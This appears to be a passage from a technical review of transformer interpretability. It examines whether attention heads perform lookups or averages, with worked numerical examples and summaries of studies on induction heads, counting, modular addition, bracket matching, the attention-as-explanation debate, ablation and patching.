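Copy suppression is still a kind of lookup, because the head selects a token by matching and its output depends on which word it finds, even though that output makes the model less likely to predict the word. The lookup reading fails only if we assume that a model retrieves a word in order to predict it. Testing the OV circuit, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers, shows whether a head promotes or suppresses the word it attends to. A single test may not be enough, because some heads do different jobs in different contexts.

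### How stable is the choice of token?

A lookup is only useful if small disturbances don't change which token the head selects. Softmax makes a sharply peaked row insensitive to small changes in the scores, because the top token keeps nearly all the weight as long as its score stays well above the others. But if a disturbance gives another token the top score, the output jumps from one token's content to the other's. Menary and colleagues call this circuit collapse. For instance, an induction circuit collapses if the previous-token head attends to the wrong neighbour.

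In most current transformers, the word a vector encodes can change the scores of a head that matches only on position. These models use Pre-Norm, which rescales each vector to a standard length before the attention layer reads it. Suppose one part of a vector encodes position, another encodes the word, and the two parts are at right angles. If the position part has length 3 and the word part has length 4, the whole vector has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 reduces the position part to 0.6. If the word part grows to length 6, the rescaled position part shrinks to about 0.45, although the position hasn't changed. The head's scores then fall by about a quarter.

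Menary and colleagues define a semantic subspace as an independent part of the vector that can determine a head's attention by itself, as position does here. They prove that under Pre-Norm, these parts interfere with one another unless each has a constant length and all are at right angles. Training may not meet these conditions exactly.

If only the query's length changes, all the scores change by the same factor and their order stays the same. Collapse requires the lengths of different keys to change by different amounts. How large a change it takes depends on the ratio of the top two scores, whereas the weights depend on their difference. Scores of 6 and 3 give the same weights as 60 and 57, about 0.95 and 0.05. But if the higher-scoring key becomes shorter and the other longer by the same percentage, it takes a 33% change to reverse the order of 6 and 3, and only a 2.6% change to reverse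 60 and 57. Equally peaked rows can therefore differ greatly in stability, so stability can't be judged from the attention pattern.

Menary and colleagues measured how often collapse happens by training small transformers to do addition and then adding random noise to the lengths of the queries and keys. In the main model, 11% noise made 1% of sharply peaked attention rows switch to a different token. In two variants, the same rate occurred at noise levels of 7.5% and 5.5%.

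The rest of the model was much more sensitive to noise. Adding 1% noise to the queries, keys and values in every layer reduced accuracy by about 10% or more. When Menary and colleagues added noise only to the queries and keys of certain rows, small amounts did little harm in rows whose largest weight was at least 0.95. Most of the damage came from rows whose largest weight was below 0.7. This agrees with the theory, but as they acknowledge, the less peaked rows may have been more common or more important to the model.

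These experiments simulate interference and don't show that it occurs naturally. Most of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median, which limits how large the effect could be in this model but doesn't show how much of the variation is interference. The noise was also independent across heads and layers, unlike interference from a shared source. Nobody has run the same test on a large language model.

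Menary and colleagues also tried normalising the queries, keys and values themselves instead of the vector they are computed from. In theory, this stops unrelated parts of the vector from affecting the match, but it didn't make the model more reliable overall. On problems like those in training, accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 91.4% for Pre-Norm. On problems more complex than any in training, it dropped to 46.8%, from 66.7% for Pre-Norm.

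## When a head attends to many tokens, is it averaging them?

Many broad heads do average, in the strict sense that several tokens each contribute a share large enough to matter. But a head that spreads its attention evenly can also copy one item that many positions have in common, pass on several items that later layers can still tell apart, or measure how many tokens there are. Its function depends on the values it combines and on the layers that use its output.

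### Heads that summarise the context

A head's score for a token depends partly on where the token is and partly on what it contains. If we write the key at position j as a positional part Pⱼ plus a remainder Eⱼ that depends on content, the exponential of the score splits into two factors:

exp(q · kⱼ / √d) = exp(q · Pⱼ / √d) × exp(q · Eⱼ / √d)

The positional factors, rescaled to sum to one, form the head's positional kernel. In the first layer, the kernel is the set of attention weights the head would assign if every position held the same token. Multiplying the kernel by the content factors and rescaling again gives the actual attention weights.

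In the first layer of GPT-2 small, three of the 12 heads have kernels that concentrate on the last few tokens, seven have kernels that decay slowly with distance, and two have kernels that are almost uniform. A head with a broad kernel can still have peaked attention. If four positions have kernel weights of 0.25 each, and one of them has a content factor 1,000 times as large as the others', that position gets an attention weight of 0.997. The model's induction heads have nearly uniform kernels because a match is useful wherever it occurs, but their attention can be very peaked.

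Six of the slowly decaying heads also respond only weakly to content, and they fit the averaging reading well. Their softmax denominators change little within one kind of text. If we treat the denominators as constant, each head's output is a sum over the visible tokens, where each token's contribution depends only on the token itself and its distance. Since the six kernels are similar, we can add the heads and calculate from the weights alone how much each word in the vocabulary raises or lowers a given neuron in the next feed-forward layer. For ordinary prose, the error from fixing the denominators is probably at most about 25% in the two worst heads.

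British spellings and references contribute positively to one neuron, and American ones contribute negatively. The heads and the neuron together work much like naive Bayes classification, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. About 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons receive a large contribution from at least one word, and most of these respond to a topic, a language or a sentiment. These calculations show what the heads supply to the neurons, but not how much the model's predictions depend on it.

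The texts that activate the British-spelling neuron most strongly are price lists full of pound signs. Averaging explains this better than the idea that the neuron detects currency. Suppose a pound sign contributes 6 and most other words contribute nothing. One pound sign among 20 equally weighted tokens then gives an average of 0.3, while a text of only pound signs gives 6. An average is always highest when the strongest token fills the whole text, so the texts that activate such a neuron most are a poor guide to what it does in ordinary prose.

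### Estimating frequencies from every match

Other heads find matches as an ordinary induction head does, and then average the tokens that followed them. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences that each came from a new Markov chain, a random process in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next one. The model had to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself, so copying one continuation wasn't enough.

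In the sequence A B A C A B B A, with three possible symbols, the current symbol is the final A. The three earlier As are followed by B, C and B.

1. The first layer stores the previous symbol at each position, as in an ordinary induction circuit.
2. In the second layer, the current A matches every position whose stored previous symbol is A. These are positions 2, 4 and 6.
3. The head gives each match a weight of 1/3. Their symbols are B, C and B, so the output is two thirds B and one third C.

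The head selects the three matching tokens as a lookup would, but its output is an average over them. Any one of the matches alone would predict either B or C with certainty.

The average isn't quite the best prediction, because A could also follow A even though it hasn't yet. In the main experiments, every set of transition probabilities was equally likely in advance. The best estimate for a symbol is then

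(c + 1) / (N + k)

where c is the number of times this symbol has followed the current one, N is the number of earlier occurrences of the current symbol that we can use, and k is the number of possible symbols.

| Next symbol | Average over the matches | Best estimate | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Early in training, the models' predictions were close to the overall frequency of each symbol (the last column), which is an average over all tokens. The models then switched quite suddenly to averaging over the matches, and their predictions came close to the best estimate. The final attention patterns agreed with the two steps above. When Edelman and colleagues made the overall frequencies uninformative, the models reached the final solution faster, which suggests that the simpler average had been delaying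 it.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed how attention itself can make the correction. They start the sequence with a special token whose value contains equal amounts of every symbol. If the second-layer head gives this token three times the weight of a match, then in the example the start token gets a weight of 1/2 and each match gets 1/6. The probability of B is then 2/6 from the matches plus 1/6 from the start token, or 1/2, and the probabilities of A and C are also exactly right.

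Half of this row's weight is on the first token, as in many rows with attention sinks. Here, though, that token's value represents the prediction the model should make before any evidence, so attending to it doesn't disable the head. With N matches, the token's weight is 3/(N + 3), so it would fall to about 9% after 30 matches.

D'Angelo and colleagues also studied sequences in which the next symbol depends on the last two symbols. Exact matches are rarer in these sequences, so their head also uses partial ones. If each matching symbol adds β to the score, the weights of an exact match, a half match and a non-match are in the ratio e²ᵝ to eᵝ to 1. With β = 2, one exact match, ten half matches and 40 non-matches would get 32%, 44% and 24% of the weight, while with a very large β the exact match would get almost all of it.

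With a start token and unrelated probabilities for each pair of symbols, the trained models attended to exact matches and the start token. When pairs with the same latest symbol had similar probabilities, the models also attended to partial matches, and a match on the latest symbol counted more than a match on the older one. In that case, they predicted better than any method that only added a fixed number to the counts of exact matches. So the spread of attention in these rows was useful, because partial matches contained relevant evidence. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can represent such frequencies for contexts of any fixed length.

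### Counting letters

A transformer can also use averages to count, as *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) showed with one-layer models. For each letter in a sequence, the model has to report how often that letter occurs in the sequence. For A B D D B B, the answers are 1, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3.

In one solution that Behrens and colleagues worked out by hand, attention is uniform. Each letter's embedding has length one and is at right angles to all the others, so the average for this sequence has components of 1/6 along A, 1/2 along B and 1/3 along D. At a position that holds a B, the residual connection adds 1 to the B component, which makes it 1.5.

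The feed-forward layer has one hidden unit for each letter in the alphabet. Each unit measures its input along its own letter's direction, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. Only the B unit stays positive, at 0.5, and multiplying that by the sequence length of 6 gives the count of 3. Multiplying by 6 would give wrong counts at any other length.

Trained models came close to this. In one model, whose attention depended only on position, each position put a weight of about 0.16 on itself and 0.09 on each of the other nine. The model answered every test sequence correctly. Behrens and colleagues then gave its feed-forward layer artificial mixtures of three letters. The predicted count depended mainly on how much of the mixture came from the letter at the current position, as the hand-built solution requires.

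### Condensing a segment for a later lookup

In large language models, a broad head can prepare information that a peaked head later retrieves. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes an example in Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter from A to D. A "gather head" in layer 16 attends from the line break after each option to the tokens of that option. An "aggregate head" in layer 17, which behaves more like a lookup despite its name, then attends from the end of the prompt to the line breaks and gives the most weight to the one after the correct option.

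Bick and colleagues first pruned the model to its first 18 layers, keeping only one head in each of the last two. They then switched off these two heads.

| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU accuracy | Accuracy on tasks without letter answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

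Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so each head is useless for this task without the other. The full model depends on them less, evidently because other heads do some of the same work. Its accuracy at recalling a number from a list of 20 words and numbers fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head, and to 62% without the aggregate head. Switching off 20 such heads in the full model lowered its MMLU accuracy from 68.1% to 38.1%, but its accuracy on the tasks without letter answers fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%.

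In another test, Bick and colleagues restricted the gather head to the tokens within each option and the aggregate head to the line breaks. They report that the pruned model still matched the original on MMLU, so the line breaks seem to hold enough information to answer the questions.

That information probably has at least two parts, because the aggregate head needs each option's meaning to find the right one and its letter to give the answer. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes the same division for a list that includes the line "scallops:50". The gather head moves both the word and the number to the line break, so that a later head can match the word and return the number. If the two parts occupy different directions in the vector, the gather head's output is a weighted average that still holds the word and the number separately.

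Sometimes attention is broad because the head can't focus sharply enough. Bick and colleagues also studied state-space models, which compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. These models have counterparts of aggregate heads, but they need more of them, and the counterparts spread to tokens around the line breaks. One state-space model, built to imitate Llama layer by layer, scored only 33% on MMLU. Replacing one of its aggregate heads with the original attention head raised the score to 44%, and replacing two raised it to 50%. The spread in these heads looks more like an imprecise lookup than a useful average.

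### Many copies of one value

If ten tokens each have a weight of 0.1 and the same value v, the head outputs v. The effective number of tokens is 10, the maximum for a row of ten, but the output would be the same if all the weight were on any one of these tokens.

This can happen because earlier layers copy information between positions, as in the hand-built transformer for tree-structured sequences, where all the leaves in a branch held the same message.

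Values don't have to be identical for this to happen in part. Suppose each value is a shared vector u plus an individual vector eⱼ. Since the weights sum to one, the output is

Σⱼ aⱼ(u + eⱼ) = u + Σⱼ aⱼeⱼ

The weighted average preserves the part that the tokens' vectors share at full strength, whatever the weights are. If the individual parts of ten vectors have length one and point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of only about 0.32. So if ten words in a French sentence each carry a "this is French" direction as well as their own meaning, a broad head retrieves the language intact and mostly averages away the individual meanings.

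The same property can be a handicap for counting. Behrens and colleagues point out that a softmax head can't count using a direction that every token shares, because that direction's weight in the output is always one. This explains why their softmax models without a start token needed about as many hidden units as there were letters, while models without softmax could work with one.

### Adding numbers with constant attention

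An average can also keep the information that later layers need from each token. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2). In one model, they fixed attention so that it gave both numbers the same weight on every input. This model added the two vectors instead of averaging them, but the sum of two vectors is twice their average.

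The model learned to place the numbers around a circle. On a clock with the numbers 0 to 11, each number would be 30° further round than the one before. The average of two embeddings is then the midpoint between two points on the circle:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 60° | 1 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 60° | 0.87 | 4 |
| 0 and 4 | 60° | 0.50 | 4 |
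| 6 and 10 | 240° | 0.50 | 4 |
| 5 and 11 | none | 0 | 4 |
| 4 and 10 | none | 0 | 2 |

Apart from pairs of opposite numbers, every pair with the answer 4 has its midpoint at 60° or 240°. Doubling either angle gives 120° (480° is one full turn plus 120°), which is the position of 4 on the circle. The feed-forward layer can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos θ| − |sin θ| is close to cos 2θ. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza algorithm because the midpoints for each answer fall in two opposite slices.

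The average loses very little here. Any midpoint other than the centre belongs to exactly one pair of points on the circle, so in principle a later layer could recover both numbers. It couldn't tell which came first, but addition doesn't depend on order. Only numbers opposite each other on the circle are a problem, because their midpoints all fall on the centre.

The trained model used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, but some pairs were nearly so. The model handled these pairs by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it fell to zero for pairs at particular distances from each other, as the midpoint calculation predicts. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. After they isolated a circle,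 the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the model's output scores, compared with about 75% for the main alternative.

That alternative, the Clock algorithm, uses attention to multiply parts of the two embeddings, which gives the sum of the angles directly. Models with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with nearly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences. Whether or not they do, the Pizza model's attention pattern would be a misleading summary of what the network computes, because the network's answer for 1 and 3 is their sum, 4, rather than their average, 2.

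### Reading a position from equal weights

Equal attention can encode a token's position. With a causal mask, the token at position t can attend to t tokens, including itself. If all the scores are equal, the first token's share of the attention is 1/t. Suppose the first token has a value of 1 in some direction and all other tokens have 0. The output in that direction is then 1 at the first position, 0.5 at the second, 0.1 at the tenth and 0.01 at the hundredth. A feed-forward layer can convert this number into a position. The RASP program for measuring the length of a text uses the same idea, without a causal mask.

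This number doesn't depend on the words in the text, so describing the head as summarizing the text would miss its purpose. The method needs a first token that differs from the rest, such as a special start token. It also becomes less precise farther from the start. The outputs at positions 10 and 11 differ by about 0.009, but those at 1,000 and 1,001 differ by about 0.000001. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring positions begin to round to the same value after about 180 tokens.

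If the head also matches content, the start token's weight can indicate the number of matches. Suppose the start token and every copy of the current letter have the same high score, and all other letters have scores too low to matter. If there are c copies, including the current letter itself, the start token's weight is 1/(1 + c). In the sequence A B D D B B, this weight is 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/3 for D.

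Behrens and colleagues found a variant of this in a trained model with a start token. Its head gave less weight to copies of the current letter than to other letters, the reverse of the earlier pattern, but the start token's weight still varied with the count. When they changed the start token's contribution directly, the feed-forward layer's predicted count changed with it. The model was 99.9% accurate and needed only two hidden units for an alphabet of 32 letters. Its prediction depended on the size of one attention weight and hardly at all on the letters' own values.

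### What an average keeps

All these cases depend on how the values are arranged and how later layers use them. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5. If their values are the single numbers 10 and 2, the output is 6. Values of 9 and 3 would also give 6, so later layers can't recover the original pair from the output. If the values are (10, 0) and (0, 2), the output is (5, 1), and doubling it recovers the 10 and the 2.

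The separation is useful only if later layers preserve it. A layer that reads the two coordinates separately has access to both items, but a layer that adds them gets 6 again, as if attention had blended the two values from the start. An average therefore keeps two items separate for the model when their values lie in different directions and a later layer reads those directions separately.

A vector with d coordinates can keep at most d items exactly separate by direction, because it has room for only d directions at right angles. With more items, some directions overlap, and reading one item picks up a little of the others. Behrens and colleagues saw this in models with small embeddings, whose counts tended to be too high. A small overlap is harmless in their task because counts are whole numbers, so the model's estimate only has to be closer to the right count than to any other. A reader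 that needs only a coarse answer can therefore use values that are less well separated.

### Separating a summary from copies

To find out whether a broad head summarises several items or retrieves one item from many copies, we need to change something inside the model. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ablation, which removes a component, from activation patching, which overwrites an internal value. Ablating the whole head doesn't answer the question, because it destroys the head's output whether that output is a summary or a retrieved copy.

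We can't answer this question by patching a single token's value either. Suppose two heads each give four tokens a weight of 0.25. The tokens' values are 10, 2, 4 and 8 in one head and all 6 in the other, so both heads return 6. Adding 20 to the first token's value raises the output by 5 in both heads.

A better test is to keep one attended token, drop the others and give the remaining token all the weight. We then repeat this for each token in turn:

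| Values | Full output | Outputs with one token kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 4, 8 | 6 | 10, 2, 4, 8 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |

We can keep only one of the tokens the head attends to and see whether the output depends on which one we keep. It will if the head is summarising the tokens, but not if it is retrieving one item that has many copies. We should also check whether the choice of token changes the model's prediction, because the value vectors may differ only in directions that later layers ignore.

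Values can also agree by coincidence. Two independent clues may both suggest a probability of 0.8, so keeping either one would give the same output as keeping both. A second intervention can distinguish this from copying. We change the word we suspect is the source and rerun the earlier layers. If the head's values at all the attended positions change together, they carry information copied from that word. If only one changes, the others had their own sources.

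Bick and colleagues' masking test comes close to the first intervention, but it let the gather head attend to every token in an option. A more informative test would let the line break attend only to the letter "B" in one run and only to the words of that option in another. If the line break needs a summary of the option's tokens, accuracy should fall in both runs. If earlier layers have already copied the whole option to each of its tokens, accuracy should hardly change in either.

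## Can an attention pattern alone show what a model is computing?

An attention pattern alone usually can't show what a model is computing. It shows which tokens a head reads from on one input, but models with very different patterns can solve the same task, and one head can do unrelated jobs in different texts. To find out what a head computes, researchers have to change something inside the model and measure the effect.

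### Nested brackets

The right attention pattern for bracket matching seems obvious. A closing bracket must match the last unmatched open bracket, so after "[" the only possible closing bracket is "]". Programs usually solve this with a stack, adding each open bracket to a list and removing it when its partner arrives. A head could do the equivalent by attending to the last unmatched open bracket, and an earlier study reported heads with such stack-like patterns.

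Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, showed that a transformer doesn't have to work this way. They studied bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, with a limit on nesting depth. Their main theorem concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. Under mild conditions, such a model can predict optimally at every length only if the two brackets of each matched pair cancel out in the second layer's attention output.

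The proof covers the case where a matched pair of brackets leaves a small remainder. We can insert that pair into a string repeatedly without changing the right answer, but the remainders add up until they far exceed the contribution of the last unmatched bracket. Because the model rescales the attention output to a fixed length, the information about that bracket fades, and the model eventually gets the answer wrong.

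This condition applies to weights and values together, so many attention patterns satisfy it. Even uniform attention can solve the task at any length, given a causal mask and a start token. For "[", a uniform head could work like this:

| Token | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | S |
| [ | 0.25 | "[" at depth 1 |
| ( | 0.25 | "(" at depth 2 |
| ) | 0.25 | minus "(" at depth 2 |

The round brackets cancel, so the head's output is a quarter of S plus a quarter of "[ at depth 1". The final token's vector encodes the current depth, which is 1, so the feed-forward layer can read off the bracket stored for that depth and predict "]". The head's attention is as broad as possible, yet the model gives the same answer as it would if the head had looked up "[".

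Training could still favour stack-like patterns, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer. The strings had two types of bracket, at most four levels of nesting and fewer than 28 brackets. Every model predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time, but most of the attention patterns weren't stack-like. They trained models with and without position encoding, using 40 random starting points for each design, and compared the models' attention weights on one string by adding up the squared differences. The average difference was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

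In models with the simple first layer that the theorem assumes, the average difference was only 0.24. Random starting points therefore produced much less variety in these models than the theorem allows, although changing the learning rate or the first-layer vectors did produce different patterns.

The models may also have learned different methods, not just different ways of carrying out the same method. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, their accuracy was far from perfect, and models whose matched pairs cancelled less completely were less accurate. Adding a training objective that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy.

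Another theorem covers models that are close to optimal. For strings of length N, it limits a matched pair's contribution to a constant divided by N, relative to the output on a short reference string. Many attention patterns also satisfy this limit. However, the theorem assumes a loss bound that shrinks exponentially with length. With the settings used in the experiments, the bound would be below 10⁻³⁹ for 33 brackets, so the theorem doesn't directly describe models trained in practice.

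Wen and colleagues also proved a similar result for weights. You can prune one large random transformer to approximate either of two quite different transformers and keep any one chosen weight matrix identical in both pruned versions, so you couldn't tell them apart from that matrix alone.

Wen and colleagues argue that their conclusions extend to more complex models, because a larger class of models contains even more solutions. This is a reasonable argument about what is possible, but it doesn't show how often attention patterns in trained language models mislead. They also accept that readable patterns can emerge. Induction heads, for example, also appear in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. The bracket results are therefore a good reason to test interpretations of attention patterns, even though they don't give us reason to expect every pattern to be arbitrary.

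### The dispute over attention as explanation

An earlier dispute concerned classifiers that read a text and assign it a label. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether the words with high attention weights are responsible for the prediction. Most of their models, none of which were transformers, used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then averaged the resulting vectors.

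They first compared the attention weights with two measures of a word's importance, which were how sensitive the prediction is to the word and how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. On film reviews, the rank correlations were about 0.37 for sensitivity and 0.30 for removal, where 1 means perfect agreement. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, the correlation with sensitivity was about 0.65.

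Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the LSTM's vectors fixed. Any set of weights over the same vectors counted as an alternative pattern, even if the model would never produce it. In one test, they shuffled the weights at random. In another, they took each text separately and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering.

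"Attention is not Explanation" often found different attention weights that left a model's prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" had almost no effect on the prediction. Such alternatives were common even when the original attention was peaked. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. In positive cases, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words gave the diagnosis away.

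The LSTM's mixing of information between words probably explains much of this, as Jain and Wallace suspected. Suppose every word's vector already encodes that the review is negative, and each vector on its own would give log-odds of −4.6 for "positive". Any set of attention weights then gives the same probability, about 0.01. As in the earlier case of many copies of one value, the weights show where the model read but not which words the prediction depended on.

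In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that a model learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, so the weights can't be treated in isolation. They also argued that one explanation isn't false just because another exists. A yes-or-no prediction is a single number, while the average film review in the data has 179 attention weights, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

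They therefore set a stricter standard, under which an alternative pattern had to come from a complete model trained across all the texts to match the original's predictions while attending differently. They found such models for several tasks. On film reviews, one had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905, and the original had 0.902. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale where about 0.69 means no overlap.

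Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the attention weights were useful outside the model that produced them by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. The table shows that network's F1 scores on two sentiment tasks and two medical tasks.

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Single sentences | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
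| Learned by the simpler network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Alternative model | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights are evidently higher on informative words, while the alternative ones usually aren't. The alternative weights may still describe the alternative model correctly, because its LSTM may have moved the useful information to other positions. The model's own attention could use that information there, even though a network given only isolated words could not.

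Two further checks showed that some of the tasks were poor tests of attention. On two sets of news articles, models with equal attention weights scored 0.960 and 0.934, compared with 0.964 and 0.942 for models with learned weights. In the negative diabetes cases, retraining the same model from a different random starting point changed its attention considerably.

Later work questioned the stricter test too. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that an alternative model has to reproduce even the original's mistakes, which may push it towards similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce alternative attention patterns in two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

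The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different attention patterns can support the same predictions in some tasks, and that researchers should therefore be cautious about treating attention as the one true explanation. They distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model actually does.

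In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then need to test by intervening on the model. This is sensible, but the 2019 dispute supports only part of it. Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with showing the value of removing heads, but Wiegreffe and Pinter removed none in their experiments. The evidence for removing heads comes from work on transformers.

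*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied how a language model responds to instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the model gave the forbidden word in the instruction 1.1% of its attention when it failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These averages over heads don't show whether the model obeyed the instruction, though they could hide differences in individual heads.

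### One head with several jobs

Even a correct account of what a head does in one kind of text may not apply elsewhere. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku that previous work had linked to line width, the number of characters since the last line break. On ordinary text, they found that it does three things:

- From a line break, it attends to an earlier line break, which helps the model work out the width of the line.
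- The model splits years such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- The model also splits long words, such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second part to the first.

In each case, the head attends to a particular earlier token, but the roles have little in common. A study that used only text with fixed line widths would miss two of these roles.

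Luger and colleagues looked at the few directions in which the head's queries, keys and outputs vary most, and found a separate cluster for each job. Later layers can distinguish the jobs because the head's output is a vector that can point in many directions. A single neuron can't separate jobs this way on its own, because it always writes along the same direction. The clusters are only suggestive. A stronger test would split the head into three, each with one job, and check whether together they reproduce the original output.

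Another of their examples shows that the attended word can be misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. Other tests suggested that this head responds to places that don't belong together. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign, the head attended most strongly from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time.

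Although the word "a" doesn't name a place, an earlier head had attended from it to the name of a Zambian charity and stored information about Zambia at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. A reader couldn't have found this connection from the pattern and the words alone.

### One job spread over several heads

The opposite problem is attention superposition, in which several heads together perform a function that none of them shows individually. Suppose head 1 gives half its weight to token A and half to token B, and copies their contents. Head 2 gives half its weight to B and half to a sink with a value of zero, and writes the negative of what it reads. The layer adds their outputs:

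(0.5A + 0.5B) − 0.5B = 0.5A

Head 1 seems to average and head 2 seems to suppress B, but together they retrieve only A.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for evidence of superposition by training a substitute for an attention layer. The substitute consists of many features, each of which detects a property at one position and carries it to others. A feature can use a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they limited each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.

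They present these results as preliminary and describe this one as moderate evidence for superposition. A mixture of heads could also help for a simpler reason, for example if several heads do the same readable job in different contexts. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, said they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. Superposition is still a plausible reason why studying single heads might fail, but nobody knows how common it is.

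### Removing a head

The simplest way to learn more than the attention pattern shows is ablation, in which researchers set a head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measure how much the model's performance changes. Much of the evidence on induction heads and retrieval heads comes from ablation.

Ablating the head tests whether the model depends on it for this task, which is one part of the head's role. It doesn't show the shape of the attention row or what operation the head performs.

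Setting a head's output to zero can affect performance differently from replacing it with its average. Suppose a head always adds about 5 in some direction, plus a small amount that depends on the text. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while using the average keeps the constant 5 and removes only the part that varies. If performance falls much more with zero than with the average, later layers probably rely on the constant.

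Kadem and Zheng list several limits of ablation. It can create internal vectors that never occur in normal use, so a drop in performance may partly result from these unusual vectors. Other heads can also take over, as they did when researchers switched off the name movers. The ranking of heads depends on the texts and on the measure of performance. Even a large drop shows only that the head is necessary, not that it is enough to explain the behaviour. If a head has several functions, a general test set also mixes their effects.

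### Patching the pattern or the values

Researchers can also replace a head's attention weights while keeping its values, or the reverse. Suppose a head attends to two tokens in each of two versions of a sentence. In version A, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the values are 10 and 2. In version B, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the values are 6 and 4.

| Weights | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|
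| A | A | 9.2 |
| B | A | 3.6 |
| A | B | 5.8 |
| B | B | 4.4 |

To patch the pattern, we save the attention weights from version B and insert them while running version A, which keeps its own values. We then run the rest of the model and check whether the prediction changes, which tests whether it matters where the head reads. We can also test whether the shape matters by replacing a peaked row with equal weights. The resulting change in the head's output depends on the operation, and the change in the prediction is evidence about the head's role.

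Jain and Wallace ran experiments of this type. Their results also show the method's main weakness, which is that changing the pattern has little effect when the values are nearly the same everywhere, even if the head's output is essential. In a transformer, the tokens of the two versions also have to line up, and the patched weights and values may form a combination the model would never produce.

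To patch the values, we keep the weights from version A and insert values from version B. This tests the operation more directly, especially if we change one token at a time. Changing only the first value from 10 to 6 lowers the output from 9.2 to 5.6. Changing only the second from 2 to 4 raises the output from 9.2 to 9.4. The output depends mostly on the first token's value, as it would in a lookup. We can again get evidence about the role by checking whether the prediction also changes.

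Value patching can't explain why an attention pattern is peaked or broad, because it takes the pattern as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes this problem in Anthropic's earlier work, which froze attention patterns to make it easier to trace how one part of the model affects another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The analysis with frozen attention shows that information about "Sally" travels from the first occurrence to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word instead of another.

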